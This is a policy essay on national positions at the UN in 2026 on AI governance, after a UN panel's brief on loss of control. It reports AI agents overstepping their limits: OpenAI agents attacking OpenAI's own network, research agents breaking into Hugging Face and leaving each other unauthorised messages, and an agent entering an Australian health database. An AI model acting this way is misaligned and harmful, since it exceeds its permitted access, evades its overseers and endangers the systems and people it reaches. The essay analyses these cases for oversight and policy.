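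The problem with an argument from drift is that it applies to almost any cooperation, however harmless the first step. Governments can also stop along the way. For example, the General Assembly could end the panel or the Dialogue when it reviews them in the session that begins in 2027. But the February vote suggests that the United States would not have the votes to stop an expansion that most other members wanted, which makes its caution easier to understand.

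Trump and Kratsios did not name the panel or its brief in the passages quoted by news agencies and the Center on International Cooperation. When Kratsios spoke of worries about control, he may have meant Bengio's, or those of Amodei and Sam Altman, who had addressed the same meeting. His remarks and Trump's therefore count as general positions on AI that happened to come in the week of the brief. Lovelace criticised the panel by name, but seven months before the brief.

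### The case for national rules

American officials have given four kinds of reasons for keeping control of AI at home. Lovelace opened her February statement with the words "with sovereignty in mind", which reflect an argument about accountability. Voters can remove a government that handles AI badly, but they cannot remove an international body. National governments can also enforce their decisions. The United States can search an American company's offices, prosecute its managers or delay a product, as it did with Mythos. The UN has none of these powers over companies such as OpenAI.

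However, accountability to American voters does little for people in other countries whom American systems affect. For example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database. Australians do not vote in American elections, and their government cannot inspect OpenAI's training runs in the United States. Under purely national rules, their protection would depend on whether American officials were willing to police American companies for the benefit of foreigners.

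The second reason is that slowing AI down would delay its benefits. Trump told the Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of a technology he expected to be "bigger than the industrial revolution". If he is right about the size of the benefits, delay would do harm. If a medicine arrived two years late, for example, patients who needed it in those years would go without it, and some of them would live in the allied countries with which Kratsios offered to share the gains. The panel gives no probability for a severe loss of control, so nobody can use the brief to show that the danger outweighs this harm.

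The same gap in the evidence means no one can show the opposite, and the panel's July report also left the economic gains uncertain. A worldwide pause could delay every benefit of more capable models, while a duty to tell other governments about a break-in would delay hardly any. Kratsios rejected a pause and new global governance in the same sentence, but delay is a much stronger argument against a pause than against new global governance.

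Washington's distrust of the UN concerns its purpose as well as its membership. Lovelace wanted the organisation to leave alone technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". American officials see that competition as a reason to keep decisions about these technologies out of an assembly where rivals vote, though governments that expect to lose it could see it as a reason to want a say. Her list of the UN's core missions began with international peace and security, and France called the September meeting on that ground. An American who accepts the list can reply only that France is wrong about AI, or that the Council can discuss the danger without creating anything new to deal with it. Kratsios seems to have taken the second view, since he came to the Council and spoke.

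The rivalry with China probably matters most. Trump told the Assembly, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and claimed a large American lead, according to Fox News reporting that Stan cites. A limit on AI development would leave that lead roughly unchanged if both countries obeyed it, but China could catch up if only American companies did. The case for a limit therefore depends on whether each country can check what the other is doing, and Amodei told the Council that governments still had to work out how to verify what models can do. Until they can, American and Chinese officials have good reason to doubt each other's promises.

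But winning a race to build a system is of little use if the winner cannot control it. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked OpenAI's own network. The argument from rivalry is strongest for dangers that come from an opponent, such as a Chinese lead in cyberweapons. It is weaker for loss of control, which each country could bring on itself and which may become more likely if developers cut testing short to stay ahead.

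### Cooperation on American terms

The United States was open to some cooperation on AI. In February Lovelace said that the Trump administration would support "like-minded nations working together" to encourage AI in line with shared values. But when more than 20 mostly European governments called for binding safety measures on advanced AI just before the high-level week, neither the United States nor China joined them.

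The United States was also willing to deal with China directly. Before President Xi Jinping's state visit that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents as one of that week's results.

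Those talks suggest that distrust of authoritarian governments doesn't fully explain the American position, since Lovelace presumably had mainly China's in mind. The form of cooperation seems to matter more. A two-country arrangement requires American consent, whereas in the General Assembly 117 other countries can appoint a panel over American objections. On substance, Washington and the UN were sometimes close. Hours before Trump spoke on 22 September, Guterres had asked the countries leading in AI to share information about emerging safety risks. A notification mechanism would share some of that information, though only between two governments and only about incidents that involve national security.

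### Disagreement within the United States

Prominent figures in the United States disagreed with Trump about the danger. Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, though Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown. Less than a week before Trump's speech, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told senators that Congress had about a year to act. Borenstein and Peltz noted that individual states were writing their own AI policies.

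Some of this dissent concerned domestic regulation rather than the UN. Hinton's deadline was for Congress, and state laws regulating AI companies are domestic too. A senator could want strict federal licensing of AI models and still agree with Kratsios about global governance.

Such a senator would have doubts about the domestic half of the administration's position. Stan reports that the technology writer Lance Ulanoff argued in TechRadar that the real message of Trump's speech was that he wanted no regulation of AI at home either. Trump's threats against AI companies and the delay to Mythos suggest that Ulanoff overstates the case. But those were decisions about particular companies, which an administration can make or reverse as it likes, and they gave other developers no general standard to meet. The argument from accountability depends on such a standard more than the other three do,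 because voters can hardly judge how well a government enforces its rules if it has not written any.

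## China: the UN as the main channel

China supports the UN institutions on AI that the United States rejects. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) called the resolution that created the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant step forward in global AI governance". China voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members. In the week of the brief, Chinese officials again said that governments should deal with AI through the UN, but they were much less specific about what China itself would have to do there.

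### Fu Cong at the Security Council

Fu Cong, China's permanent representative to the UN, told the Council on 23 September that governments should give development and security equal weight. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for global AI governance, with more representation and a stronger voice for developing countries. He asked governments to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to agree soon on a framework with broad support. Global governance here seems to mean rules that states agree among themselves, rather than a body that can give them orders.

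Fu came closest to the subject of the brief when he spoke of risks "endogenous" to AI and risks that derive from it. An endogenous risk comes from the technology itself, so the term could cover an agent that ignores its instructions. He wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation for both kinds of risk, but his examples of misuse all involved human actors: terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs. Xinhua's summary of the speech does not include the phrase "loss of control", though Fu may have used it. After the meeting, he told Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, that China and the United States had no choice but to cooperate on AI because the issue concerned humanity's future and even its survival (Chen and Jiang, 2026, *傅聪答凤凰：事关人类生存，中美必须在AI问题上合作*).

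Fu asked states to be cautious with military AI, avoid miscalculation and arms races, and leave the final decision to humans. He opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, both of which the laws of war already forbid. In June China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had called military use of AI an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China is therefore asking armies to use AI with restraint and does not expect them to give it up. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot help with this part of Fu's agenda.

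Fu used his sharpest language about access, saying every country has the right to choose AI products according to its own needs and the market. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. In his view, they slow technical progress, hurt smaller countries and split standards into incompatible systems, which endangers everyone's security. Jiemian News' *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026) reports that he also accused certain powers of politicising technology to protect a monopoly, an accusation missing from Xinhua's summary. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) translates his term for their aim as "digital hegemony".

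Fu named no country in these passages. The most likely targets are American limits on selling advanced chips to China and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Fu proposed more open-source development as a remedy. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also argued for this at the meeting, saying that open-source tools spread capability and control beyond a few companies and countries, Xinhua reported.

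China had said most of this before. When the Council first met on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador at the time, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN and warned against AI becoming a "runaway horse", as Reuters reported in *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. In December 2024, Fu told the Council that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (Zhang, 2024). In April 2026, five months before the panel published anything about loss of control at OpenAI, a Chinese envoy in Vienna described the UN as the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026).

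### Did China respond to the brief?

Xinhua covered the brief on the day it came out, with no comment from Chinese officials. Because the agency is state-owned, its story suggests that the authorities did not mind the findings circulating, but it does not commit the government to agreeing with them.

The next day a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, about AI governance and possible talks on it between the Chinese and American leaders. Guo said that all parties should work together to make AI open, inclusive and beneficial, and that China had repeatedly stated its position. He did not mention the brief in the remarks reported in China Daily's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026).

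Vice President Han Zheng gave China's speech in the general debate on 26 September, two days after President Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington. In *Address by Chinese Vice President Han Zheng at general debate*, Han (2026) devoted one sentence to AI, asking countries to "take a people-centered approach", develop AI for good and narrow the digital divide. The sentence is in his proposals on development, alongside poverty, food and energy. He did not mention AI in his proposals on security or in his later call for better governance rules in areas such as cyberspace, outer space and the polar regions. He did not name the panel or the brief in the complete Chinese text, *韩正在第81届联大一般性辩论上的讲话（全文）* (2026).

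These are general positions on AI, not direct reactions to the brief. Fu may have mentioned the panel in a part of his speech that reporters left out. Still, the Chinese government had welcomed the panel's creation and then passed up several easy chances to praise its work.

### The case for a single forum

AI agents cross borders more easily than laws do, as Australia learned when the OpenAI agent got into its government database. The same could happen to any country with computers online, even one without an AI industry. If 20 rich countries agree on safety rules, developers everywhere else can ignore them, and a government outside the group may not know whom to call when an agent breaks in. If rival blocs define an AI incident differently, a warning from one may mean little to the other. Fu's complaint about incompatible standards is therefore about safety as well as trade.

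China's insistence on development also has a practical basis. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%, according to figures from the panel's July report that Tanner and colleagues cite. Governments with so little of the technology have less reason to spend money and attention on its dangers, and they may lack the staff to notice an AI agent inside a hospital's network. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, so a forum that offered only safety would lose the interest of many of its members.

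China has organised support for this position. In May its diplomats met a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building at the UN, attended by more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations, according to Fudan University. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the group that global governance of AI "must keep pace with the times" (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026).

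The last part of the case is that governments are more likely to keep rules they helped to write. Poorer countries have seen richer ones write the rules for many earlier technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025) sets out a standard of "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits".

But the same computing figures count against a universal forum. If two countries hold nine-tenths of the largest machines, an agreement among all 193 UN members does little to control frontier AI unless those two accept limits, and either can refuse under a consensus rule. Consensus is also slow. The second Global Dialogue will meet eight months after the brief came out, by which time the complexity of the tasks AI can handle will have doubled once or twice, according to the panel's July estimate.

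### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in July 2026.

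Fu told the Security Council in September that the organisation had been established in Shanghai as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and invited more countries to join. In the summer, Tanner and colleagues had still called the organisation "proposed" and its Shanghai headquarters tentative. The two descriptions are compatible, since governments usually sign a founding agreement well before the new body has staff, a budget and a programme.

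Chinese officials present the organisation mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, released a separate action plan for AI cooperation at the July conference. The plan covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance, so safety is one of several topics on China's agenda for cooperation.

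How the organisation would fit with the UN is less clear. Fu presented the two as compatible, describing the UN as the main channel and the organisation as an open platform that supports a fair global system. If the organisation trained officials or helped poorer countries get computing power, it would do work that a two-day annual Dialogue cannot do.

Tanner and colleagues see a more ambitious goal, writing that China wants to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". This reading is somewhat more plausible because the Global Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more meeting. If the General Assembly let the Dialogue lapse after 2027, the Shanghai organisation could become the main standing body where governments discuss AI, with China as its founder and host.

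China's criticism of small circles is also in obvious tension with its founding of a body with 29 signatories. China answers that anyone may join. That does distinguish the body from a club that picks its members, but latecomers would still have to accept purposes that China and the other founders had already settled.

### What China would be bound to

Nothing Fu is reported to have said would require China to change how it develops AI. The Global Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, and China could veto any proposed in the Security Council. A framework based on broad consensus would also need China's agreement. Just before the high-level week, China, like the United States, did not join more than 20 governments in calling for binding safety measures on advanced AI.

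Several other speakers at the Council asked for specific measures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify that others were keeping their commitments, according to Xinhua. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate reporting of AI incidents. Delangue suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

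Fu's call for emergency response and cross-border cooperation could lead to an incident-reporting system like the one Altman described. But the reports of his speech mention no offer to let foreign inspectors examine Chinese frontier models or to disclose what goes wrong with them. The News International says China wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. This may mean only that each government should oversee its own companies, which would change little in China, where the state already regulates them.

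China's enthusiasm for open source is the closest it comes to offering disclosure. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Anyone with enough computing power can test these models without permission. But published weights reveal little about how a company trained a model, and nothing about the models it hasn't released, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A Chinese company could publish the weights of all its products and still keep a similar experiment secret. If a published model later turns out to be dangerous, its developer also cannot recall the weights that others have downloaded.

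In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative at a UN summit in Geneva asking organisations worldwide to pool their methods and benchmarks for evaluating AI models, Tanner and colleagues report. Shared tests would make it easier to compare Chinese and American models, but would not show whether a company had tested its most capable system or reported the results truthfully.

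The Center on International Cooperation wrote that the United States and China answered France "from opposite positions" at the Council. The two disagree about whether the world needs common rules, but they look much closer on foreign inspection, as does Russia. According to 尚 and 谭, Russia's deputy ambassador told the meeting that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. China's position on inspection matters more than the other two because China says it wants a global framework, and a framework for frontier AI is hard to trust if nobody can check the frontier models.

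A sceptic can explain China's position without assuming that China is concerned about safety. Developing countries form a majority at the UN, they like what China offers, and their support helps China argue against American chip controls. Tanner and colleagues say Xi's promotion of the new organisation positioned China "as a champion of multilateral AI cooperation". Fu replies that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and that the countries forming exclusive groups are the ones seeking dominance.

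Both sides are probably right about each other's interests. But a country that gets cheap models and training for its engineers benefits whatever Beijing's motives are. The motives matter more for safety, where China would have to give something up. China would show strong evidence of sincerity by backing mutual inspection of frontier models, since that would expose its own companies. Its talks with the United States on reporting AI incidents are a smaller test.

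### Stronger words at home

Officials and Party writers in China went further in November than the country's diplomats had in New York. On 3 November the planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That life cycle presumably starts with training, so the standards could cover unreleased research models like OpenAI's. But the announcement is a plan, and its value will depend on what the law requires and how strictly officials enforce it.

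That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

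The first warning closely resembles the panel's findings, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the panel prompted it, since OpenAI and Hugging Face had made the underlying facts public in the summer. The essay matters more as a sign of what people in the Party may now say. In 2023, a Chinese ambassador could warn in New York that AI might become a runaway horse without committing anyone in Beijing. Officials are likely to take more notice of a warning in the Party's own journal, though the essay does not set policy.

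Fu repeated little of this in his next major speech on the subject. On 24 November he told a Security Council debate on technology and conflict that AI could help keep the peace or escalate conflicts, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He again called the UN the main channel, and he warned against technological barriers and "overstretching the concept of national security". The United States restricts chip sales on national security grounds. Fu also opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs.

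UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in the same debate, did name the panel and said it gives all countries the same evidence to work from. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for common ways to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier AI, and for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". Fu and Guterres both want the UN to have the central role, but independent overseers would need access to AI companies, including Chinese ones, and a government that puts sovereignty first could refuse that access as interference in its internal affairs.

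## The European Union and other governments that want common rules

The European Union agrees with China that the UN should have a central role in governing AI. It also has its own detailed law, the AI Act, which applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. But the EU postponed part of that law in the same summer as the break-in at Hugging Face.

France, Brazil, Australia and many developing countries also want common rules, or at least a say in writing them, but for different reasons. A government that has found a foreign AI agent in one of its databases will think first about safety, while one with few computers and engineers may worry more that it will never get the technology.

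### What the EU said in New York

António Costa, president of the European Council, spoke for the EU in the general debate on 24 September. He asked for AI governance that is "accountable, transparent and regulated" and said that the industry "cannot be regulated by a few major global companies", according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). He wanted the UN to set global standards through initiatives including the Global Digital Compact and the Global Dialogue, though the Dialogue cannot make binding rules.

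Xinhua's *European leader backs int'l courts at UN* (2026) also quotes Costa as saying, "We need an AI that serves humanity, not controls it." This is close to the subject of the brief, though he may have meant companies or governments that use AI to control people. He does not mention the panel or the brief in the reported parts of his speech, so his remark counts as a general position on AI.

AI was only one of Costa's subjects that week. Xinhua's story is mainly about his defence of the International Criminal Court, and the European Council's *UN General Assembly, New York* (2026) summarises his message as a commitment to multilateralism, international law, peace and prosperity. On 23 September, the day the Security Council met on AI, Costa addressed the Council in a separate session on Ukraine (*Remarks by President António Costa at the United Nations Security Council meeting*, 2026).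 The EU has no seat on the Council, but four of its member states sat on it in 2026: France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia.

The EU had spoken to the panel directly before the brief came out. On 19 June Daphné Barbotte, of the EU's delegation to the UN, congratulated the co-chairs on their appointment and said the EU looked forward to their first report, according to *EU Statement* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. In July Roberto Viola, the European Commission's senior official for digital technology, spoke for the EU at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. In the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he calls it the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all the UN's members. Tanner and colleagues report that he also said governments needed a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

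The brief is a good example of the baseline Viola wanted, since it gives every government the same account of what the agents did and why it matters. Costa could have said so but did not in his reported remarks. Those remarks do not show whether the Commission, its AI Office or the European Parliament responded to the brief separately. The AI Office would have the most to say, because it supervises the most capable models under the AI Act.

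Costa may have kept to general principles partly because of the timing. EU governments approved their priorities for the new General Assembly session on 13 July, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on EU priorities at the United Nations* (2026). Hugging Face made the break-in public three days later.

### The delay to the AI Act

In the Security Council's AI debate of September 2025, a year before the brief, Costa described the AI Act as the world's first comprehensive set of rules for reliable AI and added, "We call for the same ambition at international level," according to the United Nations transcript.

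The Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. Its high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants, judges whether people can repay a loan or helps run critical infrastructure such as power grids. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system and step in. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU then finalised the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, which defers the duties to December 2027. The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Among other things, they require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

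The delay made Costa's appeal in 2026 less persuasive, because he was asking other governments for rules while the EU was postponing some of its own. It is also hard to reconcile with Viola's warning about a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract or keep companies. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. But if the EU, with its large staff and years of preparation, could not finish on time, a worldwide agreement on similar duties would probably take much longer.

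The 16-month delay covers high-risk uses, not the Act's separate provisions for the most capable general-purpose models, so it matters less for loss of control than it first appears to. Those provisions have applied since August 2025. They require developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks from their models, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The delay could still matter when a business uses an AI agent in a sensitive setting. A power company that installs one in 2027, for example, will do so before the supplier has to meet the Act's requirements for human oversight.

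Even without the deferral, the Act would largely not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because its duties apply mainly to models and systems that a company puts on the European market. The Act could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the break-in, since that model was a product. Other countries that copied the law as it stands would have the same gap, which matters because a company's most capable model is often unreleased.

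### France's case for the Security Council

France did more than any other European government to get AI onto the UN's agenda that week. Before the session opened, Journal du Net described AI as a French-backed priority at the UN and noted that countries still disagreed about regulation.

Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister who chaired the Council's meeting on 23 September, said that AI's capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN framework, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and set up a global mechanism to govern AI, according to 尚 and 谭. His first point resembles the panel's finding that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. However, 尚 and 谭 do not report that he cited the brief, and France had planned the meeting before the brief came out.

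France still had to explain why the Security Council should deal with AI. The UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, so a technology that only disrupts jobs or schools is a matter for other bodies. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Knowledge of a virus, for example, can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

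Someone who wanted to spread a dangerous disease used to need years of training or help from people who had it. If an AI model can supply the missing steps, more people can try, and the victims may live in any country. The Security Council acted on a similar danger in 2004, when its resolution 1540 obliged all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. A government that agrees with that resolution has some reason to let the Council discuss AI that could help those groups.

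Chemistry textbooks and search engines also spread dual-use knowledge, and nobody asks the Council to supervise them. France would therefore need evidence that AI models help people do harm they could not have done with older tools. How much AI adds may differ between writing malicious software and growing a pathogen.

The argument also concerns people who misuse AI, whereas the brief concerns agents acting without human direction. A government could agree that the Council should deal with AI-assisted bioweapons and still regard a test that went wrong at OpenAI as a matter for American regulators. The two problems overlap most in cyber operations, because an agent that can break into servers for a criminal can also do so without human direction, and the damage to victims is much the same. Xinhua reported that Bengio told the Council about three major threats from frontier AI: catastrophic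 misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.

The Council was a limited audience for a discussion about the whole world's safety. Singapore's foreign minister began his speech at the 2025 debate by saying that his country was not a member. No Chinese company was among the four briefers, although iNews24's South Korean report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날* (2026) had said the day before, citing AFP, that representatives of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek were expected to take part in the discussion.

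Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, supported France on the substance. He told the Council that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must get better at preventing accidents. He also said people would get AI's enormous benefits only with regulation in place, according to 尚 and 谭. Trump had argued the day before that regulation would stifle those benefits. Both could be partly right, because a hospital may adopt an AI system sooner if someone independent has checked it, but a slow check would delay patients' access to a good system.

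### Macron's audits and shared model

In the general debate on 22 September, President Emmanuel Macron differed in emphasis from his foreign minister and was as concerned about who owns AI as about what it might do. He said that every region should develop its own computing power, large language models and AI industry, and be able to independently examine the systems it uses. According to Xinhua, he said "We must build the capacity to audit these models" instead of depending on "a handful of private actors".

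AI auditors test what a model can do and check the developer's claims about it. They need skilled staff, computing power and access to the model. Governments can pay for the staff and computing power, but the company controls access unless a law compels it to open up. In the Hugging Face case, an auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products would have learned nothing about the message board that the company's research agents were using. METR and Redwood Research learned more because they could investigate the models' behaviour directly.

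Macron also proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model. Several countries could then use it without permission from Washington, Beijing or a company in either country. iNews24 reported that he said nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, which AFP took to mean the United States and China.

The owners of a shared model could also keep records of the whole training process, which outside auditors rarely see, and let experts from every partner country look for signs of misbehaviour. If agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages, one company's managers could not decide alone whether to tell anyone. Such access would help researchers study how unintended goals arise, which the panel considers the more serious problem.

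Joint ownership by several governments would not by itself make a model safer. Reinforcement learning can produce misaligned goals regardless of who funds it, and the partners would presumably use much the same training methods as other developers. Macron acknowledged that a race to build frontier models was already under way and said that France intended to take part. Another serious competitor would put more pressure on the others to hurry, unless the partners agreed to slow down when their tests found something alarming.

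The proposal also conflicts with France's argument to the Council that AI makes dangerous expertise too easy to obtain. If the partners released an advanced model that anyone could download and alter, they might spread that expertise further and could not take it back. They could reduce the danger by keeping hazardous material out of the training data or by delaying release until they had tested the model thoroughly. But each precaution would make the model less open or less capable, and so less useful as a substitute for American and Chinese models.

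The other obstacle is a lack of computing power. By the panel's July figures, all countries other than the United States and China hold about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Even if they all joined and contributed everything they had, the group would have two-thirds of China's share and less than a seventh of America's. This could still be enough to train one strong model, because the American total is divided among several companies. Training it would leave little computing power for the partners' hospitals, universities and businesses.

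European independence also has limits that Macron's speech, at least as reported, did not mention. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in June. Membership could help Europe get the chips that a shared model would need, but would hardly make it independent of the United States. When France hosted that month's summit of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, it invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies to lunch with the leaders. Macron wants governments to rely less on these companies, but for now he needs their cooperation.

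### Brazil and the technology companies

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil criticized a handful of companies more harshly than Macron or Costa did. He told the General Assembly that they were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, Xinhua reported. He said that failing to take up the regulation of big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission".

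Lula's remark comes closer to a direct reaction than Costa's or Macron's because he named the panel. But he mentioned it as a body that the companies were ignoring, and the reported passages do not refer to the brief or its contents.

Lula's complaint that AI companies bypass the UN is partly fair. No company needs the panel's approval to train a model, and the panel cannot demand documents from one. But the heads of three AI companies briefed the Security Council the day after Lula spoke, so they were not avoiding the UN altogether. Such briefings did not give the UN any control over what the companies built.

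Lula was more concerned with power than with accidents. An AI system that followed instructions perfectly could still make a few companies rich enough to dictate terms to governments. Better safeguards against misalignment would not prevent this, and might even make the product more valuable. Regulation aimed at this problem would deal with competition, taxes, data and the companies' influence on public debate, none of which a rule about sandboxes would change.

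### Australia's health database

The day after the general debate opened, Australia's prime minister disclosed in New York that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Until then, governments had been discussing a break-in at one technology company by another company's agents. The Center on International Cooperation lists AI agents' breaches of government systems as part of the background to that day's Security Council meeting.

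How serious the case was depends on what the agent could see and do. A statistics database may contain only totals that the government publishes anyway, or it may contain detailed records about individual patients. An agent that only read published figures would have done little harm. How it got in would still matter, because an agent with better access or a different goal might use the same route to alter or delete the data.

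The disclosure also shows why prompt reporting across borders matters. If a developer in California discovers that one of its agents has entered a foreign government's system, that government needs to know quickly which system it was, when the agent got in and whether it took or left anything. Without an agreed procedure, the developer's lawyers may decide how much to say and when. At the Council, Altman asked for secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share new threats and vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua. Such a channel would help Australia most if companies were required to use it.

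Australia had already argued for joint action, but against harms that people cause with AI. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025) warned of great dangers "if we fail to act together" and focused on fabricated images, false voices and the collapse of truth. A year later, the prime minister was talking about something an AI agent had done.

Australia's interest in common rules is easier to satisfy than Lula's or Macron's. A duty to report incidents promptly could give it much of what it needs, even if the same countries kept building AI and the same companies kept profiting from it. The Brussels Times reported that Australia has also joined Partners for Multilateralism, a new group that the EU launched with several other countries, including Barbados.

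### Developing countries on access and capacity

Many developing countries put capacity-building before safety. Capacity-building includes training engineers and officials, providing computing power and connecting people to the internet. Governments favored it over safety in six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva Dialogue. In Geneva, Guterres called for developing countries to be guaranteed access to AI.

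Rwanda has pursued this with the help of the companies that Lula criticised. On 2 July President Paul Kagame launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who leads the UN's telecommunications agency. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Nigeria, Namibia and Togo as well as executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Tanner and colleagues. The commission has said its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. A government in this position may see a company willing to pay for cables and data centres more as a partner than as a threat.

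Access alone would not give these countries much influence. The panel's July report attributes the AI divide partly to countries' unequal ability to shape how AI develops, which takes infrastructure, skilled people and capable public institutions. If a country's schools and clinics use a foreign AI system that its own experts cannot examine, the country has access but must trust someone else's judgement about safety.

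Panama has tried to work with both sides. It asked the Security Council for international standards and audits in 2025 and joined Pax Silica in June 2026. The initiative plans a pilot project with Panama's ports and customs authorities to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. These choices are compatible, because a country of about 4.5 million people cannot build a frontier model on its own and has good reason to seek both the protection of international rules and business from the United States.

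Pakistan's recent statements were about war. At a Security Council debate in November, its envoy said that decisions about nuclear weapons must remain strictly under human control, and warned that current wars were becoming "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting" (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026)). Pakistan and a neighboring rival both have nuclear weapons, so a false alarm from an AI system could matter far more to Pakistan than unequal access to chatbots.

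Although South Korea is a rich country with a large chip industry, its president, Lee Jae Myung, spoke mostly about how countries would share the gains from AI. He told the General Assembly that AI could drive prosperity but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". He said South Korea would set up a global AI hub where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities would work together on problems such as health, food security and climate change. The hub would spread useful applications of AI but would have no regulatory role.

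### Where these aims conflict

These governments can agree on a sentence about the UN's central role more easily than on a particular rule. Suppose states agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a frontier model. A government worried mainly about loss of control might welcome the cap because it would give researchers time to improve safeguards. Macron could object that it would stop Europe from catching up with the present leaders. African governments, which have even less computing power, could object for the same reason.

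An exemption for latecomers would address that objection but weaken the cap. Companies could move their training to exempt countries, some of which would have fewer people able to supervise it. Climate negotiators have struggled with a similar problem for decades, because the countries that did least to cause the danger object to slowing their growth to reduce it.

A promise to share AI widely would get useful systems to clinics and tax offices in poorer countries sooner, but each agent with access to a sensitive database adds another place where something can go wrong. The promise would do less harm if it included money for people to secure and monitor those systems. Governments that ranked capacity-building first were therefore not necessarily rejecting safety, since a country without trained staff could not notice an intruding agent or enforce a rule against one.

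Independent testing has the broadest appeal. Panama and France have asked for audits, and Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July discussion generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the existing government safety institutes. One laboratory in Kigali or São Paulo could serve safety, independence and fair access by checking whether an agent obeys its instructions, whether it works in local languages and whether a seller's claims are true.

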